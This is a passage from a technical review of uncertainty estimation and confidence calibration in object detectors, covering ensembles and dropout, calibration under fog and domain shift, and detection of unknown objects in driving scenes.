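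Retraining may also be impossible once a detector has passed its safety tests. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the trained detector unchanged and uses a Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the weights could move before the detector fitted the training data noticeably worse. For each new frame, the method uses this estimate to shift the weights very slightly in ten random directions and records how much each box moves. On CenterPoint, a lidar detector, this took 542 milliseconds per frame, compared with 525 milliseconds for ten dropout passes. The standard Laplace calculation took 10.6 seconds because it needs a separate backward pass for each of nine values in about 97 boxes.

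Zhang and colleagues then flagged every box with above-average uncertainty. Their method flagged 40% of the boxes that were inaccurate by IoU, while dropout flagged 9%. But their other figures imply that their method also flagged about 36% of the accurate boxes, compared with about 6% for dropout. A flag from the new method was therefore a poor guide to whether a box was inaccurate. The test used ordinary nuScenes data, without a deliberate shift.

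### Which boxes belong together?

To measure how much a box varies between passes, one must first work out which boxes show the same object. A detector returns a list of boxes on each pass, and the lists can differ in length. A network that estimates a single value, such as a steering angle, does not need this matching step.

The usual method sorts the detections from all passes by score and takes them one at a time. Each detection joins an existing group if the class matches and the IoU exceeds a threshold; otherwise it starts a new group. Each group then becomes one detection, with an average box and a covariance.

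This procedure fails in crowded scenes. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes of the same size, 40 pixels wide, and one is 12 pixels to the right of the other. The IoU is 0.54, so with a limit of 0.5 their detections form one group. Even if every pass places both boxes perfectly, the merged box lies halfway between them, with a standard deviation of 6 pixels. The output then has one box for two pedestrians, and its stated uncertainty reflects only the distance between them. A higher limit would separate them, but it could also split the boxes of a single object whose position is uncertain. Each of the resulting groups would then have a small spread, even though the passes disagree.

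Yang and colleagues used a limit of 0.7 and still saw neighbouring objects merge. When they allowed only one detection per pass in each group, the results got slightly worse, because a single pass sometimes detects the same object twice and the duplicates became false positives. *Query2Uncertainty* attributes the poor results of dropout and ensembles on nuScenes to the same kind of merging among closely spaced objects, such as traffic cones and barriers.

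Non-maximum suppression causes another difficulty because it normally removes most of the overlapping boxes before the grouping starts. Harakeh and colleagues argue that this discards much of the information about position, so the spread of the remaining boxes is only weakly related to the real error. BayesOD instead groups the candidates before suppression and combines them, giving more weight to those with smaller variances. On four datasets, this lowered an error measure for box uncertainty by 10% to 13% compared with the next best method.

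The combination assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Ten candidates with a variance of 16 each would give a combined variance of 1.6. But neighbouring candidates come from nearly the same pixels and probably share much of their error, so the combined variance can be far too small. *UncertaintyTrack* (Lee and Waslander, 2024) uses covariance intersection, which allows for an unknown correlation between the candidates. For ten identical estimates, it would leave the variance at 16.

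### Dropout and ensembles on current detectors

GroupEnsemble, a method by Yang and colleagues, uses less computation to obtain several sets of detections from a DETR-type model. These detectors start from a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, each of which produces one detection. A training method called Group DETR uses several sets of queries to speed up learning and normally keeps only one after training. GroupEnsemble keeps five sets and processes them in parallel, without letting one set influence another.

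They compared this with dropout and a five-member ensemble on Cityscapes street scenes, with and without simulated fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. All methods used the same image encoder, so the times below cover only the decoder, which turns image features into detections. D-ECE is in percentage points, and a higher PDQ is better.

| Method | D-ECE, clear | D-ECE, fog | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog | Decoder time | Parameters |
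|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 11.8 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| GroupEnsemble | 10.4 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 10.4 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 19.1 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

The ensemble had the best calibration, and in fog it was almost as well calibrated as the single detector was in clear weather. Dropout was fast here only because Yang and colleagues ran its five samples in parallel. None of the methods did much for accuracy in fog, where AP fell from 37.8–39.2 to 26.1–26.6. D-ECE does not count objects a detector misses.

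The rule for merging scores mattered more than the choice between dropout and an ensemble. In clear weather, GroupEnsemble's D-ECE was 14.1 when it averaged the scores in each group, worse than the single detector, and 13.4 when it used the highest score. It reached 10.4 only when Yang and colleagues multiplied the highest score by the share of query sets that had found the object. Under this rule, an object that only two of the five sets detect keeps 40% of its highest score, so repeated detection can reveal objects that the detector finds only some of the time. It can't reveal an object that every set misses, because there are no detections to group.

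Müller and colleagues tested dropout on two fast detectors, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, and on Faster R-CNN. They compared it with stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers at random, and with DropBlock, which removes connected regions of the image features. They fine-tuned the detectors with these random changes switched on, because even small changes damaged the results after too little fine-tuning. DropBlock severely reduced the accuracy of the two fast detectors unless it acted only on the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features.

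With 20 passes on COCO, stochastic depth gave RT-DETRx a lower calibration error than dropout (0.073 against 0.088) but also a lower AP (46.3 against 48.4). YOLOv8x showed the same trade-off, with calibration errors of 0.035 for stochastic depth and 0.060 for dropout, although the two versions used different operating thresholds, which can affect the comparison. Dropout was both more accurate and better calibrated on Faster R-CNN.

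COCO-O tests detectors on familiar objects in bad weather, sketches, cartoons and tattoos. AP dropped sharply on these images, but entropy rose only slightly for every method, so entropy alone gave little sign of how badly the detectors were doing. Entropy changed least on YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, which Müller and colleagues suspect are inherently overconfident. Averaging over 80 mostly irrelevant classes may also have compressed the entropy values.

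### Disagreement between decoder layers

A DETR-type detector refines its queries through several decoder layers, commonly six, and can produce a set of detections after each. For each query and class, *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) measures uncertainty as the variance u of the logit (the raw value that the network converts into a score) across these layers. It then multiplies the final logit by 1 − tanh(u).

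For example, a final logit of 2 corresponds to a score of 0.88. If the variance is 0.5, the logit shrinks to 1.08 and the score falls to 0.75. A negative logit also moves towards zero, which raises a low score. The detector also applies this adjustment during training. It needs no additional passes or box grouping because each query keeps its identity from layer to layer.

The meaning of this disagreement is less clear. Each layer refines the previous layer's output, so a large change may be a successful correction. Agreement is also weak evidence, because all the layers use the same image features. Kuzucu and colleagues had already cast doubt on Cal-DETR's benefit for class scores, and *Query2Uncertainty* found that layer disagreement did poorly for boxes too. The variance of box positions across six layers of a camera detector on nuScenes gave a miscalibration area of 0.32 (the worst possible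 value is 0.5), compared with 0.04 for a trained variance head.

### Evidence instead of probabilities

Evidential networks try to separate conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence in a single pass. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence for it, e, and an amount against it, c. The probability p and the uncertainty u are

p = (e + 1) / (e + c + 2)

u = 2 / (e + c + 2)

The probability p is 0.5 both with no evidence and with 49 units of evidence on each side, but the uncertainty u is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. This difference in u could distinguish an unfamiliar vehicle from a blurred pedestrian with the same score. The loss penalises evidence for wrong answers during training, but, as with a variance head, this cannot guarantee low evidence on unfamiliar images.

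Earlier designs, such as *RESFL* (2025), use a different kind of distribution for boxes than for classes. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for both. YOLOv8 already divides the possible distance to each edge of a box into 16 bins and computes a probability for each bin. Ev-YOLO instead computes evidence for each bin, and the uncertainty of an edge is 16/(E + 16), where E is the total evidence across its bins.

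An ordinary and an evidential YOLOv8n were trained on KITTI, then tested on KITTI, nuScenes and MUSES, which contains driving scenes in bad weather. For both models, box uncertainty is measured as the entropy over the bins. The error-ranking figures below give the chance that a wrong detection has higher box uncertainty than a correct one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Model | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
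|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP at IoU 0.5 | ordinary | 91.0 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| AP at IoU 0.5 | evidential | 86.3 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Error ranking | ordinary | 79% | 83% | 88% |
| Error ranking | evidential | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Calibration error | ordinary | 0.034 | 0.154 | 0.188 |
| Calibration error | evidential | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The evidential model ranked errors much better on all three datasets, although its AP on KITTI was almost five points lower. However, its evidence-based uncertainty ranked errors slightly worse than entropy did, at 93% to 95%. The benefit may therefore come from how the new loss shapes the bins rather than from the amount of evidence. The ordinary model also ranked errors better under shift, perhaps because many of the additional errors were easy to recognise.

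The tiny calibration errors need similar caution, because many low-scoring wrong detections can lower the average error, as the dummy boxes did for ATSS. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to mild underconfidence. With an AP below 7 on MUSES, either the detector misses most of the cars and pedestrians or its correct detections are lost among false ones. The uncertainty of the reported boxes can help only with the false detections.

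## Why do confidence scores go wrong when weather, light or place changes?

A detector's weights stay the same when a car drives into fog or crosses a border, so identical pixels still get identical scores. But the chance that a detection with a given score is correct can change. The new scene may contain more clutter, such as reflections and posters that can pass for objects, or more objects that are hard for the detector to recognize, such as small ones. The image may also be so degraded that real objects no longer produce the features the network relies on. These changes affect the scores differently, but a real change of weather or place usually brings more than one.

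### More clutter

Suppose a detector on a road in daylight scores 200 real objects and 50 pieces of clutter at about 0.8. Four in five of these detections are correct, so the score is calibrated. On a wet evening, the road has as many objects but four times as much clutter because of reflections and street lights. If objects and clutter are each as likely as before to score 0.8, the detector now gives that score to 200 of each, and only half of these detections are correct.

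Bayes' rule describes the general case:

odds of being correct = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the number of real objects divided by the number of pieces of clutter. The likelihood ratio is the share of real objects that get a given score, divided by the share of clutter that gets it. In the example, the prior odds fell fourfold and the likelihood ratio stayed the same, so the odds of being correct fell from 4 (a probability of 0.8) to 1 (0.5). Likewise, detections that were right 95% of the time would now be right 83% of the time, and those that were right 50% of the time would be right 20% of the time. If clutter instead became four times rarer, the scores would be too low, and detections scored 0.8 would be right 94% of the time.

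The detections are still in the right order in both cases. Dividing all the odds by four would correct the scores on the wet evening, but finding that number would require labelled images or some other estimate of the clutter.

The camera check for emergency braking described earlier is probably an example of this. It missed no more obstacles in the evening than during the day, but the odds that a confirmation was correct fell by a factor of nine.

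### A different mix of easy and hard detections

A detector can be calibrated on average but not for any particular kind of object. Suppose that detections scored 0.8 are right 50% of the time if the box is small and 90% of the time if it is large. If a quarter of the boxes are small, the fraction that are right overall is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.80, which matches the score. With a wider lens, three quarters of the boxes might be small. The fraction then falls to 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60, even though the detector is as reliable as before on each size of box.

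Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, tested three detectors on COCO and found that calibration error depended on the position and size of the bounding box. For R-FCN, a two-stage detector, the error increased towards the edges of the image, where pedestrians stepping into the road often first appear.

They also showed that an average can hide this. After they corrected the scores of SSD, a single-pass detector, without using box information, its D-ECE was only 1.3. But when they grouped the detections by box width and height as well as by score, the error was 10.7, barely below the 11.4 before correction. A correction that used width and height reduced it to 4.7.

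Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, proved that this bias also lowers accuracy. Expected average precision (AP) is highest when detections are ranked by their true chance of being correct. For an image with two objects and two detections, one 90% likely to be correct and the other 50%, their formula gives an expected AP of 0.69 if the more reliable detection has the higher score and 0.59 if it has the lower one. A detector that scores small and large boxes on different scales will sometimes rank such pairs in the wrong order.

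Removing the bias improved accuracy only slightly. It raised the AP of CenterNet on COCO from 40.3 to 40.6, and that of a smaller version from 29.6 to 30.1. Two-stage detectors gained nothing, and larger models tended to gain less. These detectors are now old, but the 2026 study described earlier also found that the scores of open-vocabulary detectors partly reflected object size.

A new mix of objects can also improve calibration. Huseljic and colleagues tested detectors trained on COCO on images from another dataset, Open Images. For giraffes and elephants, which were about 50% larger in the new images and fewer per image, Faster R-CNN's calibration error for the highest class probability fell slightly, from 0.061 to 0.058. For ten traffic-related classes, the error rose from 0.057 to 0.135, and DETR's rose from 0.036 to 0.067. Some of this increase may come from missed objects, because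 the measure treats each one as a fully confident "background" answer. The entropy of the class probabilities barely changed on the traffic images, so it did not reveal that calibration had worsened.

### Degraded images

Fog, darkness and blur change the features that the network computes. To see how this can affect the scores, suppose the network reduces each candidate to a single number, x. In clear weather, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for real objects and −1 for clutter, and the two are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that a candidate is real is then 2x, so a detector that converts 2x into a probability is perfectly calibrated.

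Fog might make objects and clutter look more alike, which would move the centres to +0.5 and −0.5. Or it might make only the objects fainter, moving their centre to 0 and leaving the clutter at −1. The detector still computes its scores from 2x, with these results:

| | Clear weather | Objects and clutter more alike | Only the objects fainter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among detections scored 0.9 | 90% | 75% | 83% |
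| Correct among detections scored 0.8 | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Correct among detections scored 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| Correct among detections scored 0.2 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Objects kept at a threshold of 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| Clutter kept at a threshold of 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 16% |

In both kinds of fog, high scores are too high and low scores are too low. When the fog makes only the objects fainter, the detector misses half of them, but its precision falls only from 84% to 76%. Adjusting the scores could make them calibrated again, but it could not separate objects from clutter as well as before, because their scores now overlap more.

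In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of synthetic fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground, and tested a YOLOv5 detector trained on clear images. Their results resemble the case of fainter objects. Recall had fallen from 0.919 to 0.382 by the third level, and no confident true positives were left from about the fifth. The remaining true positives still had a mean IoU of about 0.75 at every level. However, the share of wrong detections also rose with the fog, which the simple model would explain partly by the loss of correct ones.

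Most of the drop in AP came by the third level of fog. AP was 56.7 in clear images, 37.3 at the lightest level of fog, 18.8 at the third and 2.2 at the tenth. A test with only clear images and the thickest fog would not have shown how quickly the detector failed.

A second detector, trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, had an AP of 46.3 at the third fog level. The images therefore still contained enough information to find most of the drones, and the first detector failed because it had learned features that did not work in fog. At the tenth level even the second detector reached only 9.3, probably because the fog had hidden most of the information.

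### Does calibration error rise?

In image classification, calibration error usually rises as images become more corrupted. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found a steady rise with corruption severity on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. Results for detectors are much less regular.

*Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2022), an early study, tested Faster R-CNN and the single-pass detector FCOS on several changes of conditions. It used the densest of the three synthetic fog levels available for Cityscapes. It also used BDD100K, which contains American driving scenes, and Sim10k, which consists of images from a video game. Training on Sim10k and KITTI used only the car class.

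| Detector | Change from training to test data | D-ECE | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Cityscapes to synthetic fog | 15.1 → 18.4 | 44.9 → 20.4 |
| FCOS | Cityscapes to BDD100K | 15.1 → 19.5 | 44.9 → 19.5 |
| FCOS | Sim10k to Cityscapes | 16.1 → 12.2 | 79.2 → 37.6 |
| FCOS | KITTI to Cityscapes | 15.1 → 13.0 | 94.1 → 37.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes to synthetic fog | 16.2 → 8.4 | 38.3 → 22.7 |
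| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes to BDD100K | 16.2 → 16.3 | 38.3 → 23.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Sim10k to Cityscapes | 23.7 → 13.9 | 66.2 → 33.9 |

AP fell by 39% to 60% in all seven cases, but D-ECE rose clearly in only two, stayed the same in one and fell in four. The same fog increased FCOS's calibration error but halved Faster R-CNN's.

Calibration can improve even when accuracy collapses. D-ECE ignores missed objects, so losing many hard, poorly scored objects can lower the average error. A change of conditions can also cancel an existing bias. If detections scored 0.6 are right 80% of the time in clear weather and 65% of the time in fog, their calibration error falls from 20 points to 5, even though the detector has become worse.

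In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested the detectors on ACDC, a set of driving scenes recorded in real weather in Switzerland, with 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The table gives each detector's calibration error in percentage points, calculated the same way as D-ECE, and the share of AP it lost at night.

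| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | AP lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 | 50% |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 63% |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors give more reliable confidence in bad weather. That conclusion needs caution, because many low-scored boxes could explain YOLO's very low values. Those values also do not reflect a serious loss in recall. For pedestrians at night, YOLOv8m's recall fell from 0.54 to 0.32, although its precision rose from 0.74 to 0.78.

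The AP losses are uncertain too, because AP here weights four classes equally and the night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For cars alone, the detectors lost 22% to 34% of their AP at night. DETR was already weak in clear weather, with an AP of 28, perhaps because the shared training schedule did not suit it.

### Are the scores always too high?

Calibration error doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, but precision sometimes can. DETR's precision at night was between 0.06 and 0.35, depending on the class. Scores can't go below zero, so they can't be too low by more than the precision. If the precision and calibration error were measured on the same detections, an error of 58 points must therefore come mostly from overconfidence. Faster R-CNN's precision for cars fell from 0.48 to 0.18 at night, which also suggests that its scores were too high.

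Detectors can also be underconfident when conditions change. Munir and colleagues found both overconfident and underconfident detections in reliability diagrams for FCOS under changed conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* used a model fitted on BDD100K to estimate the chance that each YOLOv8x detection was real. In real fog, detections with an estimated chance of about 9% were real 17% of the time.

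The processing after the network also affects whether confidence scores are too high or too low. Huseljic and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's raw probabilities for giraffes and elephants in the COCO dataset were too low, but the ones left after filtering and duplicate removal were too high. Lowering all scores in bad weather therefore may not make them more accurate.

### What this does to a fixed threshold

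More clutter and fainter objects call for opposite changes to the operating threshold. If clutter increases fourfold, a detection needs a score of 0.94, rather than 0.8, to have an 80% chance of being correct, so the threshold should rise. In the simple model with fainter objects, a detection with an even chance of being real scores only 0.27. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.27 would raise recall from 50% to 69%, but it would also nearly double the share of clutter that the detector keeps, from 16% to 31%.

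In most measurements at a fixed threshold, missed objects are a larger problem than wrong detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* set a threshold at which YOLOv8x missed 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K. At the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. In the test mentioned earlier of Faster R-CNN on a new driving dataset, the detector missed 58% of objects, while only 13% of its detections were wrong.

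Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, found the same pattern when they tested three sizes of YOLO11 in five levels of fog. In detectors trained only on clear images, recall fell much more than precision. But in the emergency-braking check, false detections were the larger problem.

### Synthetic fog and real weather

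Most synthetic fog comes from one formula, which mixes each pixel of a clear image with the colour of the fog:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × t + fog colour × (1 − t), where t = exp(−β × distance)

The number β sets the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, the densest level in Foggy Cityscapes, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 37%. Pouladi and colleagues, whose own levels run from 0.4 to 3.6, warn that values of β from different studies are not comparable, because the distances may be in metres or on an arbitrary scale. Levy Birkental and colleagues made the fog thickest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones were, instead of estimating distance. At the heaviest level, AP was about 2 with this fog and 11.4 with uniform fog.

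The main advantage of synthetic fog is that the objects, their sizes and the background stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the degraded image. For the same reason, it leaves out the extra clutter and different traffic that real weather can bring. It also leaves out effects such as headlight glare and drops on the lens.

Real weather includes all of these, but they are hard to tell apart. Mahin and colleagues compared clear American scenes with Swiss scenes in bad weather, so their results mix the effects of weather and place. The five detectors lost at most 3% of their AP in real fog, whereas FCOS lost 55% in dense synthetic fog. The real fog may have been thinner, or the Swiss scenes may have been easier in other ways. Testing the same detectors on clear Swiss images would help separate these explanations.

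A method that improves detection in synthetic fog may not help in real fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a method that raised AP from 23.4 to 42.3 on the synthetic images of Foggy Cityscapes. On real fog images from DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, the same method scored 20.4, while the comparison detector scored 21.4.

Corruption tests are an even weaker guide to how confidence will behave when the place changes. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared image classifiers on corrupted images and on unfamiliar kinds of a known class, matched so that accuracy fell equally on both. Average confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted images but by only 9.9 on the unfamiliar kinds. If detectors behave similarly, one that becomes suitably less confident in fog could still be overconfident about unfamiliar buses and delivery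 vans in another country.

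## What happens when a detector meets an object it was never taught?

A detector trained on buses has the right class for an unfamiliar bus, but it may have no class for a sofa on a motorway. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two failures with such unknown objects. The detector may draw a box around the object and label it as a known class, for example by reporting a giraffe as a horse, or it may miss the object entirely. A car can still brake for a mislabelled object, although it may expect the wrong kind of movement. If the detector misses the object, the car gets no warning.

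Ordinary training makes the second failure more likely. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes* that training treats every object outside the class list as background. If a few training images contain unlabelled sofas, the detector learns to give them low scores, as it does for road and sky.

### Scoring the boxes a detector draws

Most methods for unknown objects keep the detector's boxes and compute an extra score for each one. A box that scores below a threshold counts as unknown. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of detections on familiar images pass.

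The simplest score is the highest class probability. It works only if the detector is unsure about unknown objects, but detectors are often confident about them. Du (2025) explains in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* that ordinary training minimises errors on familiar data without allowing for anything else, which leads to overconfidence on unfamiliar data. In an example from *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

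The energy score combines the logits (raw values) z of all the classes:

score = ln Σ exp(z)

In a detector like Faster R-CNN, the class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give a highest probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 5, 0 and −5, but the energy scores are 10.0 and 5.0. If an unknown object produces lower logits for every class, the energy score can be used to detect this even when the highest probability cannot.

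Feature-distance methods compare the network's features for a box with those of known objects. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D² = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the list of features for the box, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance of the features around their class averages. D² uses the covariance to give more weight to features that vary little within a class. Suppose one feature averages 10 for cars and is uncorrelated with the others. A value of 14 adds 16 to D² if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 4. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance to the most similar stored examples.

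Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) trains the detector's box classifier to separate real objects from artificial outliers. To create the outliers, VOS fits a bell-shaped distribution to the box features of each known class and samples from its sparse edges. After training, it scores each box by its energy.

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on publicly released versions of Faster R-CNN. The detectors were trained either on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, or on the driving scenes of BDD100K, then run on COCO images chosen to contain none of the known classes. The AUROC is the chance that a random detection from a familiar image scores higher than one from these COCO images, so guessing would give 50%. The other columns show the share of detections on the COCO images that pass as known when the threshold keeps 95% of detections from familiar images.

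| Method | AUROC, VOC | AUROC, BDD100K | Wrongly accepted, VOC | Wrongly accepted, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 83.2% | 75.9% | 72% | 81% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 77.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 88.1% | 97% | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 90.1% | 60% | 43% |
| VOS | 89.6% | 86.5% | 46% | 46% |

None of these methods was best on both datasets, and the Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing on VOC. Even in the best result, the method accepted 43% of the detections it should have flagged.

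A score can flag an unknown object only if the detector has drawn a box around it. Suppose there are ten unknown objects on a road, and the detector draws boxes around four, labeling them as cars or pedestrians. A perfect score would flag all four and reach an AUROC of 100%, but the car would still get no warning of the other six. VOS has the same limit even though it involves new training. As Ilyas and colleagues note, its outliers affect how the network classifies a box but not whether it proposes one.

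### Ignored objects in the standard benchmark

The comparison above uses a benchmark that became standard with VOS. Its test images are supposed to contain no known classes, so it counts every detection on them as wrong. Montoya and colleagues examined the images and found people or parts of people in 106 of them, dining tables in 142, and other known classes in 4. Many labels for the table scenes named only the food, forks or glasses, so the benchmark counted a correct detection of a dining table as an error.

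The benchmark also leaves out images without detections. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K reported nothing above its operating threshold in 59% of the Open Images test images and 45% of the COCO ones. When trained on VOC, it reported nothing in 27% of the Open Images test images and 36% of the COCO ones. In the worst case, the published AUROC was therefore computed on only about 40% of the images. The benchmark counts a detection regardless of where it is in the image. If a detector misses a camel but reports a false car in the background, a method that flags the car gets full credit.

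FindMeIfYouCan removes the overlapping images, adds new ones and sorts the resulting 7,767 images by how closely their objects resemble the known classes:

- Near objects resemble a VOC class, such as zebras (horses), foxes and bears (dogs) or laptops (televisions).
- Far objects do not closely resemble any VOC class.
- Farther objects are everyday objects shown to a detector trained on BDD100K.

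The benchmark then matches the detector's boxes to the labelled unknown objects, using an IoU threshold of 0.5. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that the detector boxes and flags as unknown. Open-set error is the share that it labels as a known class. The detector missed the remaining objects, which have no matching box.

Montoya and colleagues tested ordinary and VOS-trained versions of Faster R-CNN, as well as YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, with about a dozen scores. Average unknown recall was about 14% for unknown objects similar to the training classes. For less similar objects, it was about 3% with scores that used the class outputs and 9% with scores that used only internal features. The open-set error also fell as objects became less similar. The detectors ignored most unknown objects in every group, and ignored the least familiar ones most often.

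The AUROC did not show this. On the farther images, the best feature-based score for ordinary Faster R-CNN had an AUROC of 96.6% for COCO and 97.7% for Open Images. It was easy to tell that the boxes were wrong, but few of them were on the labelled objects.

The recall figures depend on the operating threshold, which Montoya and colleagues chose for accuracy on known classes. A lower threshold would leave more boxes to score, and probably produce more false alarms. The farther group was also tested with a detector trained on different data, so object similarity may not explain the whole drop from near to farther.

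### Rejecting a whole image

In a 2023 benchmark by Oksuz and colleagues, a detector can reject an entire image instead of reporting the objects in it. The image's uncertainty is 1 minus the average confidence of its three most confident detections. For example, confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.2.

Using only the top three detections avoids the many low-scoring boxes in the raw output. For Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, the AUROC was 94.1% with the top three, 84.1% with the average of all detections and 20.9% with their sum. The sum grows with the number of detections, which may explain why it did worse than guessing.

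Engineers also need to set a threshold for rejecting an image, but they usually have no images of the unknown objects the detector will meet. Oksuz and colleagues blacked out every labelled object in their validation images and used the altered images as stand-ins.

The main test used 45,000 images with known classes, three corrupted copies of each, and 110,000 images without known classes. Four detectors trained on COCO separated the uncorrupted images from those without known classes with an AUROC of 94% to 95%. The AUROC was above 99% for house numbers and 97% to 98% for photographs of plants and animals, but only 84% to 86% for images from Objects365, whose everyday objects are much more like those in COCO. Two detectors trained on driving scenes reached 97% to 98% overall and 95% on Objects365.

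The benchmark also gives each detector a single score, the harmonic mean of three results: how well it accepts and rejects images, its accuracy and calibration (measured by LaECE) on clean images, and the same on corrupted images. One poor result pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. The best COCO detector, Deformable DETR, scored 43.5%. It got 88.9% for accepting and rejecting images, but only 41.7% for its detections on clean images and 29.6% on corrupted ones. The best driving detector scored 44.7%.

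### Why distant novelty is easy to flag but hard to find

Low scores can explain both these results and FindMeIfYouCan's finding that the least familiar objects were the hardest to find, although the two seem to conflict. When a detector trained on everyday objects processes a picture of a house number, even its most confident detections have low scores, so the image gets a high uncertainty and the operating threshold removes the boxes. A zebra looks enough like a horse to get a high score, so the detector keeps its box, but the image gets a low uncertainty.

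Oksuz and colleagues suggest that training on background examples, which can outnumber object examples by about 1,000 to 1, keeps detectors' scores from becoming drastically overconfident on unfamiliar images. The same training may also cause detectors to ignore unknown objects.

An unknown object on a real road usually appears alongside familiar ones. If a camera frame shows three cars, each scored 0.95, and a sofa that gets no box, the image's uncertainty is 0.05, the same as it would be without the sofa. In Oksuz and colleagues' tests, the images with unknown objects contained no known ones, so the high AUROC is little evidence that a detector would reject this frame. Uncertainty also rose as they corrupted images more severely, so a rejection alone does not show whether the cause is an unknown object or bad weather.

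### Comparing each box with similar boxes

Lee and colleagues returned to scores for individual boxes and treated each decision as a hypothesis test. They assumed that a box contained a known object and calculated how unusual its features would be in that case. A single threshold for all boxes works badly because objects that are small or cut off by the edge of the image can look unusual even when they belong to a known class.

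The paper illustrates this with invented numbers. Known objects have an average distance from the training data of 10 if they are small and 0 if they are large, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Unknown objects are 2 units farther away in each group. Ranking all boxes together gives an AUROC of 71%, because large unknown objects are closer to the training data than small known ones. Comparing boxes only with others of the same size gives 92%.

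Their method, PLUM, takes the features from the last layer of the backbone. Later layers exist only to find known classes and may discard what distinguishes an unknown object. PLUM computes the Mahalanobis distance, adjusts it for any remaining effect of box size, and compares the result with n reference boxes of known objects from the same size group, all of which either touch the image edge or do not, like the box in question:

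u = (1 + number of reference boxes at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

The test flags a box as unknown if u is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. The giraffe reported as a horse had a u of 0.002, while a real horse had 0.92. If there were 999 reference boxes, a u of 0.002 would mean that only one was as unusual as the giraffe. At a level of 0.05, the test wrongly flags at most 5% of the known objects in each group on average, provided that the new box and the reference boxes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

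In the comparison on COCO images, PLUM reached an AUROC of 91.5% with VOC and 95.1% with BDD100K, higher than any method in the table above. It also spread false alarms more evenly across groups of boxes. With a single ranking for all BDD100K boxes, the share of known boxes flagged at the 5% level ranged from 0% to 36.6% across groups, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% with PLUM.

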